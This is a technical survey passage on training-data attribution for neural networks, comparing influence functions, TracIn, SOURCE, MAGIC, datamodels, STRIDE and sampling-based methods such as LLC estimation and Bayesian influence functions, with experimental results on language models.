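Ruis and colleagues used the same method to ask whether language models solve maths problems by retrieving answers from their training data. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They tested each model on 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions about simple arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations. For every question, they ranked the same five million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the model's full answer.

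The researchers found the answer to factual questions among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model, both times split across separate documents, and never with the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain documents with steps of the solution, but they ranked outside the top 500.

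The influential documents for reasoning more often showed how to solve the problem. The top 100 included a document that explained how to calculate a slope or gave code for it for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on another with different numbers. The same was true of most of the other reasoning tasks, but not of most factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn a procedure from many documents and apply it to new numbers.

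Similar wording could produce the same correlations, so they repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Most of the correlations disappeared, though some of the original correlation seemed to come from the way the models formatted their steps.

The main weakness is that five million documents are a small part of the pretraining data. The models might rely more on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the top documents supports them, but a sample can't rule it out. They also computed the curvature and document gradients with the original models but the query gradients with fine-tuned versions, so the scores don't account for the effect of fine-tuning. Finally, code was overrepresented both among the documents that made correct reasoning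 more likely and among those that made it less likely, so its influence is large, but adding more code wouldn't necessarily help.

They also tested the scores by retraining, though only on fine-tuning data. They removed the examples with the most positive influence, fine-tuned again with five different data orders, and compared the results with those from removing examples at random or by gradient similarity.

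| Test | Random removal | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity on Wikipedia text, 300 examples removed | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| 7B model, reading comprehension accuracy, 2,000 of 8,000 removed | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 7B model, multiple-choice accuracy, 2,500 of 10,000 removed | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Higher perplexity and lower accuracy mean the removed examples mattered more. EK-FAC did best in all three rows, but on reading comprehension its lead over gradient similarity was no larger than the variation between runs. The accuracy results are encouraging because influence functions estimate changes in a smooth quantity such as the log-probability, and it wasn't obvious that they would also find examples that affect how many answers are right.

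### Searching more text and larger models

Compressing the training gradients lets researchers search much more text. With TrackStar, Chang and colleagues (2024) searched a pretraining corpus of more than 160 billion tokens for a model with eight billion weights, without sampling or filtering the corpus. That is over 60 times as much text as Ruis and colleagues searched, but the model was less than a quarter the size of their larger one. Quirke and colleagues provide software that stores compressed gradients in a searchable index, so a new query doesn't need another pass over the data.

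*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) is among that year's largest applications and covers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. In these models, an uncompressed gradient for one example takes up 2 to 62 gigabytes. For the largest model, storing gradients for a million examples would take 62 petabytes.

Retraining such models many times would have taken too much compute, so the paper measures how closely the compressed scores reproduce EK-FAC's rankings. They matched those rankings much more closely than scores from other compression methods, especially when storage was limited. In the largest model, the match was still improving at the highest storage limit tested, so compression was still losing some information. The paper justifies using EK-FAC as the reference with experiments on GPT-2, where settings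 that matched EK-FAC more closely also tended to predict the results of retraining better. In the larger models, compression preserves most of EK-FAC's ranking, but whether that ranking is right at 32 billion weights remains untested.

Checking influence scores against retraining takes a lot of compute, even for a narrow question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, and validating the scores took about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining.

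## Estimating influence from the training run or from repeated training

Influence functions use only the final weights, so they don't account for when an example appeared or how later training changed its effect. If a network trains on one dataset and then another, the formula treats the two as a single dataset and assumes the final weights are optimal for both. This assumption fails if the network has forgotten part of the first dataset. Other estimators follow the training run itself or repeat training on different subsets of the data.

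### Adding up gradient products

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which divides the fall in the query's loss among the training examples. If each training step uses one example, TracIn credits that example with the step's effect on the query's loss, and the credits over the whole run add up to the total fall in that loss.

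For a small step of size η, the change is approximately ηqᵀg, where q and g are the gradients of the query and the example at the weights of that moment. On a small digit classifier, this approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. Replaying every step would take too much computation, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints:

TracIn score = Σₖ ηₖ qₖᵀgₖ.

The checkpoint-based score assumes that, between checkpoints, each example appears once and the step size is constant. With a single checkpoint, the score is just gradient similarity. Pruthi and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were the most informative, because gradients are small late in training.

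In a test of TracIn, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were deliberately given wrong labels, and all the images were ranked by their influence on their own loss. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer.

TracIn keeps the training set fixed and tracks how the network changes over time, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains. It therefore doesn't estimate the effect of removing an example. If the data contain two copies of an image, removing one may change almost nothing, but TracIn assigns influence to both. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, which is true for finding the sources of a behaviour but not for predicting the result of retraining.

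TracIn also does not account for what happens after each step. Later steps can undo most of an early change, but the sum still counts that change in full.

### Carrying early changes forward

Unrolled differentiation keeps track of what later steps do to an early change. Suppose gradient descent on the total loss uses the update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ). Let rₜ be the estimated change in the weights at step t from removing one example. Differentiating the update with respect to that example's share of the loss gives

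rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + ηgₜ, with r₀ = 0.

The first term carries forward the effect of leaving the example out of earlier steps, and the curvature Hₜ determines how much of that effect remains. The second term is the direct effect of leaving the example out of this step.

For example, suppose the ten labels for the one-weight network from the previous section average 1 and the weight starts at 0. H is 10, so with η = 0.05 the factor 1 − ηH is 0.5 and each step halves the effect of the earlier ones. The table shows the estimated effect of removing a label of 3.

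| Step | Weight before the step | g | Carried forward | Added | r after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.075 | −0.125 | −0.20 |

After two training steps, the weight is 0.75 with the label and 0.5425 without it, so the actual change is −0.2075. TracIn gives −0.275 because it adds the two direct effects without halving the first. After 100 steps, TracIn's total is about −10, while the actual change has settled at −0.22.

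This error is largest in steep directions, where later steps quickly erase an early change. In flat directions, I − ηH is close to I, so simple addition is nearly right. TracIn therefore gives steep directions too much weight relative to flat ones.

If training continues on this quadratic, r converges to H⁻¹g, the influence function estimate. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions also approximate unrolled differentiation after long training when the loss is not convex.

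The recursion needs little memory, but every training example needs its own r. Running the recursion backwards removes the need for a separate r. The backward pass starts with the query gradient, Δ_T = q, and computes Δₜ = (I − ηHₜ)Δₜ₊₁ for each earlier step. An example used at step t then contributes ηΔₜ₊₁ᵀgₜ to the change in the query. In the example above, with the weight itself as the query, the contributions are −0.125 from step 2 and −0.075 from step 1, which again add up to −0.20. One backward pass scores every training example for one query, but it needs the weights from every step in reverse order.

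### Splitting the run into segments

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that no one had applied exact unrolling to a network with more than about 300,000 weights. The paper's approximation, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments. Within each segment, it treats the average gradient, average curvature and step size as constant, and the random variation at different steps as independent.

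The recursion then has a simple solution. Along a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps does two things:

- It multiplies the effects of earlier segments by e^(−ηKσ).
- It adds a new effect of g(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ, where g is the component of the example's average gradient in that direction.

In the three-weight network, 45% of any earlier effect survives a segment of 50 steps with a step size of 0.2 along the valley floor, where the curvature is 0.08. The new effect reaches 55% of its final size there. Across the valley, where the curvature is 4.9, essentially nothing from earlier segments survives and the new effect is complete. Examples seen early in training therefore influence the final weights mainly through flat directions.

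The factor (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK). SOURCE with one segment is therefore close to an influence function whose damping is set by the length of training rather than chosen by hand.

In practice, SOURCE uses EK-FAC for the curvature. The experiments used six checkpoints in three segments. This took about six times as much computation as an influence function because SOURCE computes the training gradients and curvature at every checkpoint. The table shows the LDS for a small classifier trained on part of FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

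| Method | One training run | Scores averaged over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

(TRAK doesn't simply average its ten runs but combines them in its own way.) A faster version of SOURCE, which averages the weights within each segment, halves the computation and scored 0.42 with one run. SOURCE also had the highest LDS on all the other tasks, except on CIFAR-10 when the methods combined ten runs.

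SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. When Bae, Lin and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels and stopped training after three epochs, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did better than both. They also trained networks on one dataset and then another, and asked which examples from the first dataset affected the final network. In that test, SOURCE typically did better with one training run than the other methods did with ten.

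### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the backward pass exactly. It saves a small number of states and recomputes the others as needed, which avoids storing the weights from every step. For a run of T steps, this takes on the order of T log T training steps but only about log T stored states. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

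They tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training examples and retraining. With 1% of the data removed, its LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-weight language model fine-tuned with LoRA, the LDS was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas the estimates from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

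These scores depend on fixing all the randomness in training. Every retrained model starts from the same weights and sees the same batches in the same order. Removing an example means giving it zero weight in its batch, so the other examples keep their places. Any difference between two models then comes from the data, which makes a perfect prediction possible.

The usual test also varies the random seed, and the resulting noise limits the LDS of even a perfect method. Fixing the seed removes that limit but makes the comparison harder for EK-FAC and TRAK, because they don't use the order of the examples and can't predict effects specific to one run. The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 therefore partly reflects a difference in what the methods estimate. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would estimate influence for the training procedure in general,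 but each seed requires another run and another backward pass.

MAGIC has other limits:

- **Large removals:** MAGIC still extends a rate of change in a straight line, so its LDS falls as the share of removed data grows to 20%.
- **Unstable training:** A small change in the data has to produce a small change in the gradient through the run. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition and need changes first. One workaround is to treat the weights after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't measure the influence of anything the model saw earlier.
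- **Many queries:** For one CIFAR-10 query, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. However, those methods can reuse most of their work for the next query, and MAGIC has to start again. A thousand queries would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

Sindlinger and colleagues left both SOURCE and MAGIC out of their evaluation because of the difficulty with many queries.

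### Regressing outputs on the training data

Datamodels, the regressions that Ilyas and colleagues fitted to networks trained on random subsets, don't use gradients at all. Each query has its own linear formula:

predicted output = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't. The coefficient wᵢ is the example's estimated influence, averaged over the other examples that might be present. Each trained network provides one measurement for every query, so additional queries require almost no extra computation.

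Predictions made by summing separate effects almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 networks trained on each new subset.

Accurate estimates require many networks. A simpler version compares the average output of the networks that saw an example with the average output of those that didn't. If N examples have effects of similar size and M networks each train on a random half of the data, the sampling error in each estimated effect is about √(N/M) times the effect itself, even without training noise. For the FashionMNIST classifier above, with about 6,000 training images and 512 networks, the error is about 3.4 times the effect. The measured LDS was only 0.11, below TracIn's. With the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, the formula gives an error of about 0.4 times the effect.

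This calculation assumes that every example matters about equally. If only a few examples matter for each query, a regression that favours zero coefficients can find those examples with far fewer measurements.

### Simulating subsets with small operators

STRIDE relies on this kind of sparsity and replaces the retrained networks with small add-ons to a single model. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, apply it to language-model pretraining as follows:

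1. Assign each training example to 10 of 1,000 subsets at random.
2. Freeze the trained model and attach a small "steering operator" for each subset. An operator reads the model's activations at a late layer, compresses them to 32 numbers and uses these to shift the model's predictions.
3. Train the operators to improve predictions on their own subsets while leaving predictions on other examples unchanged. An additional penalty pushes their effects to add up.
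4. Apply all 1,000 operators to a query and record how much each one lowers the loss.
5. Find a sparse set of example scores whose sums over the subsets match these 1,000 measurements.

The operators are trained without using any retrained models, although the paper describes them as fitted to the results of actual retraining. Applying an operator is more like training a little more on a subset than simulating training without that subset.

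The largest experiment had about 11.4 million examples, so the regression has 11,400 unknowns for every measurement. According to the theory, the number of subsets must be proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of examples and k is the number that matter. For k = 50 this expression is about 617, which is below the roughly 1,000 subsets used, but the theory does not specify the constant of proportionality. It also assumes that the effects add up exactly and that the other n − k examples have no influence.

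Dagli and colleagues support the sparsity assumption by showing that STRIDE's scores are concentrated on a few examples, with about 55 non-zero scores for a typical pretraining query. This is weak evidence, because the regression penalises non-zero scores and would tend to give a sparse answer even if influence were spread widely. Grosse and colleagues, by contrast, found influence spread over many sequences.

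With the settings listed in the paper, each operator also trains on only about 160 examples, drawn from a subset of about 114,000. Most of the 11.4 million examples are therefore never used to fit any operator, and it is unclear how the method could measure their individual effects.

STRIDE nevertheless had the highest LDS in the comparison, which used 256 models retrained on random subsets at each size.

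| Method | 286 million weights | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion | Hours at the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-embedding similarity | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| LoGRA (influence with projected gradients) | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| AirRep (a text encoder trained to predict influence) | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Not run | 116.1 |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |

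The claim that STRIDE is over 12 times faster comes from comparing it with AirRep at the largest size. AirRep was too slow to finish there, so its time is extrapolated and it has no LDS. All the scores are low. Text similarity, which doesn't use the trained model, did better than LoGRA at the largest size. The pretraining comparison doesn't include EK-FAC, SOURCE or MAGIC. STRIDE had the highest LDS on two of the four fine-tuning datasets, and AirRep had the highest on the other two.

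Another test in the paper is less favourable. It measures how much a query's log-probability changes after one training step on the query's top-scoring examples, then subtracts the change after a step on random examples. The difference should be positive if the scores identify helpful examples. It was negative in 10 of 12 pretraining tests, though always small. The paper treats negative values as a success, which contradicts its own formula.

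### What has to be saved from training

All of these methods need the training data. They differ in what else a developer has to keep.

| Method | Saved from the training run | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Final weights | A curvature estimate and a gradient for each training example |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and the step sizes | A gradient for each training example at every checkpoint |
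| SOURCE | Several checkpoints, the step sizes and the number of steps | The same gradients, plus a curvature estimate at every checkpoint |
| MAGIC | Starting weights, optimizer settings, random seeds and the exact order of the batches | Three to five training runs per query |
| Datamodels | Nothing, if the training procedure can be repeated | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs, shared by all queries |
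| STRIDE | Final weights | Training 1,000 small operators, then one sparse regression per query |

An outside researcher who has only the final weights and the data can use influence functions or STRIDE. The researcher can also use TracIn and SOURCE if the developer releases checkpoints. MAGIC requires the most planning because the developer has to make training smooth and repeatable before the run begins.

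## Sampling nearby weights instead of inverting curvature

Damping makes the Hessian invertible, but it also changes the estimates. Other methods avoid the inverse by sampling many weight settings near θ* and using the losses at those settings to measure the shape of the loss.

### Why the inverse doesn't exist

A trained network's Hessian usually has no inverse because continuous families of weight settings compute the same function, so the loss is flat along them. Besides the rescaling of ReLU layers, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, list several such families:

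- If two hidden units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output.
- If a ReLU unit stays inactive on all the data, its outgoing weights can take any value.
- If two neighbouring layers have no activation function between them, multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse changes nothing.

Some families exist at every weight setting, while others, such as inactive units, depend on the particular weights and data.

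Zero curvature is also ambiguous. A loss of u⁴ and a loss that does not depend on u both have zero curvature at u = 0, so the Hessian there cannot distinguish them, even though u⁴ limits how far the weight can move.

### Counting directions by volume

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, covers models in which many weight settings give the same function. It describes the region around θ* by its volume. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within r of the minimum, and call their volume V(r). As r approaches zero,

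V(r) ≈ c · r^LLC · (log 1/r)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and m is its multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out.

In an ordinary bowl, the low-loss region has a width proportional to √r in every direction. With d weights, its volume shrinks like r^(d/2), so the LLC is d/2 and each direction contributes 1/2. A direction that doesn't affect the loss contributes 0 because its width never shrinks. A direction in which the loss rises like u⁴ contributes 1/4.

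Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give the example of a loss of (u + v)² in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the settings with loss below r form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip's length is fixed and its width is proportional to √r, so the LLC is 1/2. The two weights therefore count as one constrained direction.

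| Loss near the minimum | Rank of the Hessian | Area when r falls 100-fold | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2 | Falls 100-fold | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 1 | Falls 10-fold | 1/2 |
| u² + v⁴ | 1 | Falls 32-fold | 3/4 |
| u²v² | 0 | Falls slightly less than 10-fold | 1/2, with m = 2 |

A small network in which one weight backs up another can produce the last row. Suppose the output is a + b − ab, the target is 1, and both weights equal 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v². Its Hessian is zero at the trained weights, and deleting one weight has no effect, but the LLC shows that the data constrain the pair.

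Rescaling ReLU layers doesn't change the LLC, because it only multiplies volumes by a constant. This is an advantage over the variance of a single weight, which does change. However, the LLC counts constraints without measuring their strength. For a loss of ½k²(θ − 1)², the LLC is 1/2 for any k, although deleting the weight (setting θ to 0) raises the loss by ½k².

### Estimating the LLC with SGLD

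For most networks, nobody can compute the LLC exactly. The usual estimator, which Lau and colleagues developed, has four steps:

1. Define a localised posterior, a probability distribution that favours low loss and stays near θ*:
 p(θ) ∝ exp[−βL(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²].
2. Start at θ* and repeat the update for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):
 θ ← θ − (η/2)[β∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + √η ξ,
 where a batch of data supplies an estimate of ∇L, scaled up to the full dataset, and ξ is a list of independent standard normal numbers.
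3. Discard the early samples and average the loss over the rest.
4. Multiply the average rise in loss by β:
 LLC ≈ β[average of L(θ) − L(θ*)].

The gradient term pulls the weights towards low loss, the γ term pulls them back to θ*, and the noise keeps them moving.

The **inverse temperature**, β, controls how strongly the loss restricts the samples. With β = 1, the loss has the same weight as in an ordinary posterior. Theory recommends a value proportional to 1/log N, at which the estimate becomes unbiased as the dataset grows, under certain conditions. (Papers that use the average loss write Nβ in place of β.)

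The **localisation strength**, γ, is the precision of a Gaussian prior centred on θ*. In a completely flat direction, the samples have a standard deviation of 1/√γ.

The **step size**, η, affects accuracy and speed. In a direction with curvature σ, the samples should have a variance of 1/p, where p = βσ + γ. With exact gradients and a quadratic loss, their variance under SGLD is 1/[p(1 − ηp/4)]. This is a third too large when ηp = 1, and the samples diverge once ηp reaches 4. The direction with the highest curvature therefore limits the step size. Smaller steps are more accurate but slower, because the samples need several times 1/(ηγ) steps to reach their full spread in flat directions.

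A quadratic loss shows what the estimate measures. A direction with curvature σ has variance 1/(βσ + γ), so it raises the average loss by ½σ/(βσ + γ). Multiplying by β and adding up the directions gives

estimate = ½ Σ s/(1 + s), with s = βσ/γ.

Each s is the curvature relative to the localisation. For three directions with s = 99, 1 and 0.01, the estimate is

½(0.99 + 0.5 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.75.

The true LLC is 1.5, because all three directions have some curvature. But at this temperature, the estimate includes nearly all of the first direction's contribution, half of the second's and almost none of the third's. Multiplying β by 100 raises the estimate to about 1.25. If a network's curvatures have no clear gap between large and small values, the estimate keeps growing with β without leveling off.

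The fraction s/(1 + s) is also the fraction σ/(σ + γ/β) that a damped inverse keeps when the damping is γ/β. For a quadratic loss, the sampling estimate therefore gives no information beyond the eigenvalues of H. Sampling may have an advantage when the loss departs from its quadratic approximation.

The formula also assumes that θ* is a minimum. If it isn't, the samples can drift to a lower loss than they started with, and the estimate becomes negative.

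### Testing samplers where the LLC is known

Existing proofs that SGLD converges usually assume that the gradient of the loss grows no faster than linearly with the norm of the weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails even for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without activation functions. With N layers, the squared error is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so the gradient for a two-layer network grows as the cube of the norm.

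Deep linear networks are useful for testing because mathematicians have found formulas for their LLCs. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed optimal weights for networks with up to about 100 million weights and compared the estimates from five samplers with the exact values. They used a single sampling run for each network.

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but with plain SGLD many runs diverged at those step sizes. Two versions that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less. They were also better at ranking networks by LLC, which matters when researchers use it to follow changes during training. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the version based on the optimizer RMSProp because it fails obviously when the steps are too large, while the version based on Adam becomes inaccurate without clear warning.

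Accuracy also depended on how flat the loss was around the chosen weights. SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at the flattest optimal weights but was accurate at more typical ones, where the adaptive versions overestimated it. This comparison used networks with only about 10,000 weights because computing the exact LLC for typical weights becomes too slow in larger networks.

The benchmark shows that local sampling can work at a large scale even without a proof. But deep linear networks lack some kinds of flatness found in other models, and constructing their weights avoids starting away from a minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried a small transformer, where the RMSProp version gave steadier estimates than SGLD. The transformer's true LLC is unknown, so this test measures the estimates' consistency, not their accuracy.

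### Influence as a covariance

The same samples can estimate the influence of training examples. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, ask how the average of a query over the posterior would change if one training example had more weight. Adding ε copies of an example with loss ℓ multiplies the posterior density by exp(−εℓ). Differentiating the average of the query Q at ε = 0 gives

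influence of adding the example = −Cov(ℓ, Q).

The Bayesian influence function is the covariance between the loss on a training example and the loss on a query, computed by recording both losses at every sampled weight setting. It doesn't require inverting the curvature matrix or computing the gradient of the query's loss. If weight settings with a higher loss on the example also tend to have a higher loss on the query, training more on the example should lower the query's loss.

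To recover the classical formula, replace each loss with its linear approximation. If δ is the displacement from θ*, the covariance of gᵀδ and qᵀδ is qᵀCov(δ)g. Under a Gaussian approximation with β = 1, Cov(δ) is (H + γI)⁻¹, so the influence is

−qᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹g.

This is the damped influence function for adding an example, with γ as the damping. For the earlier training example and query in the three-weight network, γ = 0.1 gives a change of −0.21, the same as a damping of 0.1. The covariance is negative because the samples spread along the valley, where weight 2 falls as weight 1 rises.

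The next term in the expansion involves the curvature of both losses, and the full covariance includes all higher-order effects. Using a different temperature changes the damping to γ/β and divides all the scores by β.

At every sample, Kreer and colleagues run the network on all the candidate training examples and all the queries, which takes D(n + q) forward passes for D samples, n candidates and q queries. After its fitting stage, EK-FAC needs only one gradient per candidate if it batches the queries. Sampling is therefore attractive when there are few candidates and the model is large. Searching the five million documents that Ruis and colleagues used would take ten billion forward passes with 2,000 samples.

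Sampling also works for any differentiable network and can compare individual tokens. A forward pass computes a separate loss for each token, so calculating the covariances between the losses of all pairs of tokens requires no further passes. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found high correlations between the losses for "She" and the French "elle", and between those for "3" and "three".

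They measured running time on the Pythia models, using 400 training sequences, 18 queries and 2,000 samples. For the largest models, sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same peak GPU memory. But they fitted EK-FAC on a million sequences and moved some of the work to the CPU to save memory. The fit can also be reused, so the gap would narrow with more queries or candidates. They did not retrain these larger models to test accuracy.

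The retraining tests used smaller networks. For a CIFAR-10 image classifier with about two million weights, the Bayesian influence function and EK-FAC had similar scores, and both did better than TRAK and gradient similarity. The Bayesian influence function scored slightly higher than EK-FAC when the pool of candidate images was small and slightly lower when it was large. EK-FAC was about five times faster. The scores varied a lot between random seeds, and the small differences between the two methods could come from approximation errors.

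These scores are not directly comparable with most published LDS values. Park and colleagues rank the random subsets separately for each query, but the formula in Kreer and colleagues' appendix ranks the queries within each subset. A method could score well under that formula by identifying queries that are sensitive to training in general, without identifying which training examples affect them.

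In the CIFAR-10 experiments, γ was 10,000 and Nβ was 200, which corresponds to a damping of 50 for the average loss, compared with 10⁻⁸ for EK-FAC. To first order, the sampling method should therefore resemble gradient similarity in every direction with curvature well below 50, yet it scored higher. Higher-order effects might explain this, or the sampler may not have reached its intended distribution.

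The Bayesian influence function did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, on Wikipedia text and checked each method's influence estimates against 100 retrained models. The Bayesian influence function scored 0.110 with the best settings from a wide search, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models, but they have not shown that better sampling closes it. The evidence for the method's accuracy therefore comes from a small image classifier rather than from the language models used to show its speed.

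### Components and changes in the data

Researchers can also apply the LLC estimator to one part of a network, such as an attention head, while holding all the other weights at their trained values. This gives a component-level, or refined, LLC. It resembles a conditional variance, because the other weights can't readjust. With the loss (u + v)², each weight has a component-level LLC of 1/2, and the LLC of the pair is also 1/2. Adding up component-level values therefore counts a shared constraint more than once.

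Susceptibilities describe how a component would respond to different data. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how much the overall loss rises when only one component moves, and ask how the average rise would change if the training data contained, for example, slightly more computer code. As with influence, the answer is minus a covariance, here between this rise and the difference between the losses on the new and old data.

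A version for single tokens shows which predictions a component supports. Once the component's average is subtracted, a negative value means that disturbing the component in ways that raise the overall loss also tends to make the token less likely. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token. In a transformer with three million weights, the patterns of values separated the heads that continue repeated sequences from the heads that handle common phrases, two groups that earlier work had already identified by other means.

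### Curvature and causal effects in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested whether local geometry agrees with the effects of removing parts of a larger language model, Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. The task was to close nested brackets in the right order. The final model ranks the correct closing bracket first among all tokens 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are often legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

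The model has 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues removed components and traced their effects, without using geometry, to identify 26 that work together on the task. They then measured all 144 components at each of the 154 checkpoints the developers saved during training.

At each checkpoint they compared two quantities for every component:

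- **Curvature:** the trace of the component's Fisher information on the bracket task, with each weight matrix measured relative to its typical weight size.
- **Causal effect:** how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero.

Their loss measures how far the predictions move from the checkpoint's own, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum and the curvature there is never negative.

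Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the Fisher trace correlated with changes in causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, and an independent set of bracket strings gave similar results. The correlation between the two quantities themselves was only 0.15.

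However, much of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median across all components and got nearly the same correlation. Two other measures were more specific. One was the LLC estimate for a quadratic loss at a very large β, which roughly counts the constrained directions. The other was how sensitive the predictions were to slightly scaling the component's output.

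| Measure | Correlation with the component's own changes | Correlation with the median component's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The 0.97 is less surprising than it looks, because removing a component is the same as scaling its output to zero. The result shows that the effects of small changes to components predict how the components rank under a large change. The count of constrained directions worked mainly for components outside the bracket circuit, and for the 26 components inside it, the correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by more strongly affecting directions that the task already constrained, which doesn't add to the count.

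A component's Fisher trace also depends heavily on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues swapped groups of weights between checkpoints and attributed only 21% of the changes in the trace to the component's own weights, compared with 44% to later layers and 35% to earlier ones. This fits the finding that the trace largely follows a shared trend.

At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate at a moderate temperature ranked the components much as removing them did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Measuring all the weights on one absolute scale, with a smaller perturbation, raised the two correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. These estimates therefore depend on the choice of scale, although the exact LLC does not.

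Because the eight heads in the first layer are redundant, removing all of them together had a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Changes in their summed Fisher traces followed the sum of the individual effects (0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03). Their joint LLC estimate was 5.8% below the sum of the individual estimates, which indicates that the heads share some constraints.

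### How far the samples move

For the comparisons above, Ji and colleagues measured close to the trained weights instead of relying on SGLD. They defined a region in which the model's predictions stay nearly the same. One of its limits was an average divergence of 0.02 nats (the unit of log-probability loss). They then ran SGLD on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints to test whether its samples would stay inside the region.

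| SGLD settings | Median movement, relative to typical weight size | Runs ending inside the region | Whole-model loss on closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | 0 | – | 1.38 |
| Standard, γ = 100, η = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, γ = 100, η = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Weak localisation, γ up to 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Strong localisation, γ = 10⁶ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

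With standard settings, SGLD moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. The noise alone explains this. After 160 steps with η = 10⁻⁵, it moves each weight by about √(160 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.04, which is larger than most weights. A longer run would have moved the weights further, because γ = 100 allows a spread of 0.1 in flat directions.

At the smaller step size, the loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81 because the gradient term had in effect fine-tuned the model on the bracket data. The LLC estimate was then negative in nearly every case, with a median of −172, even though a true LLC cannot be negative.

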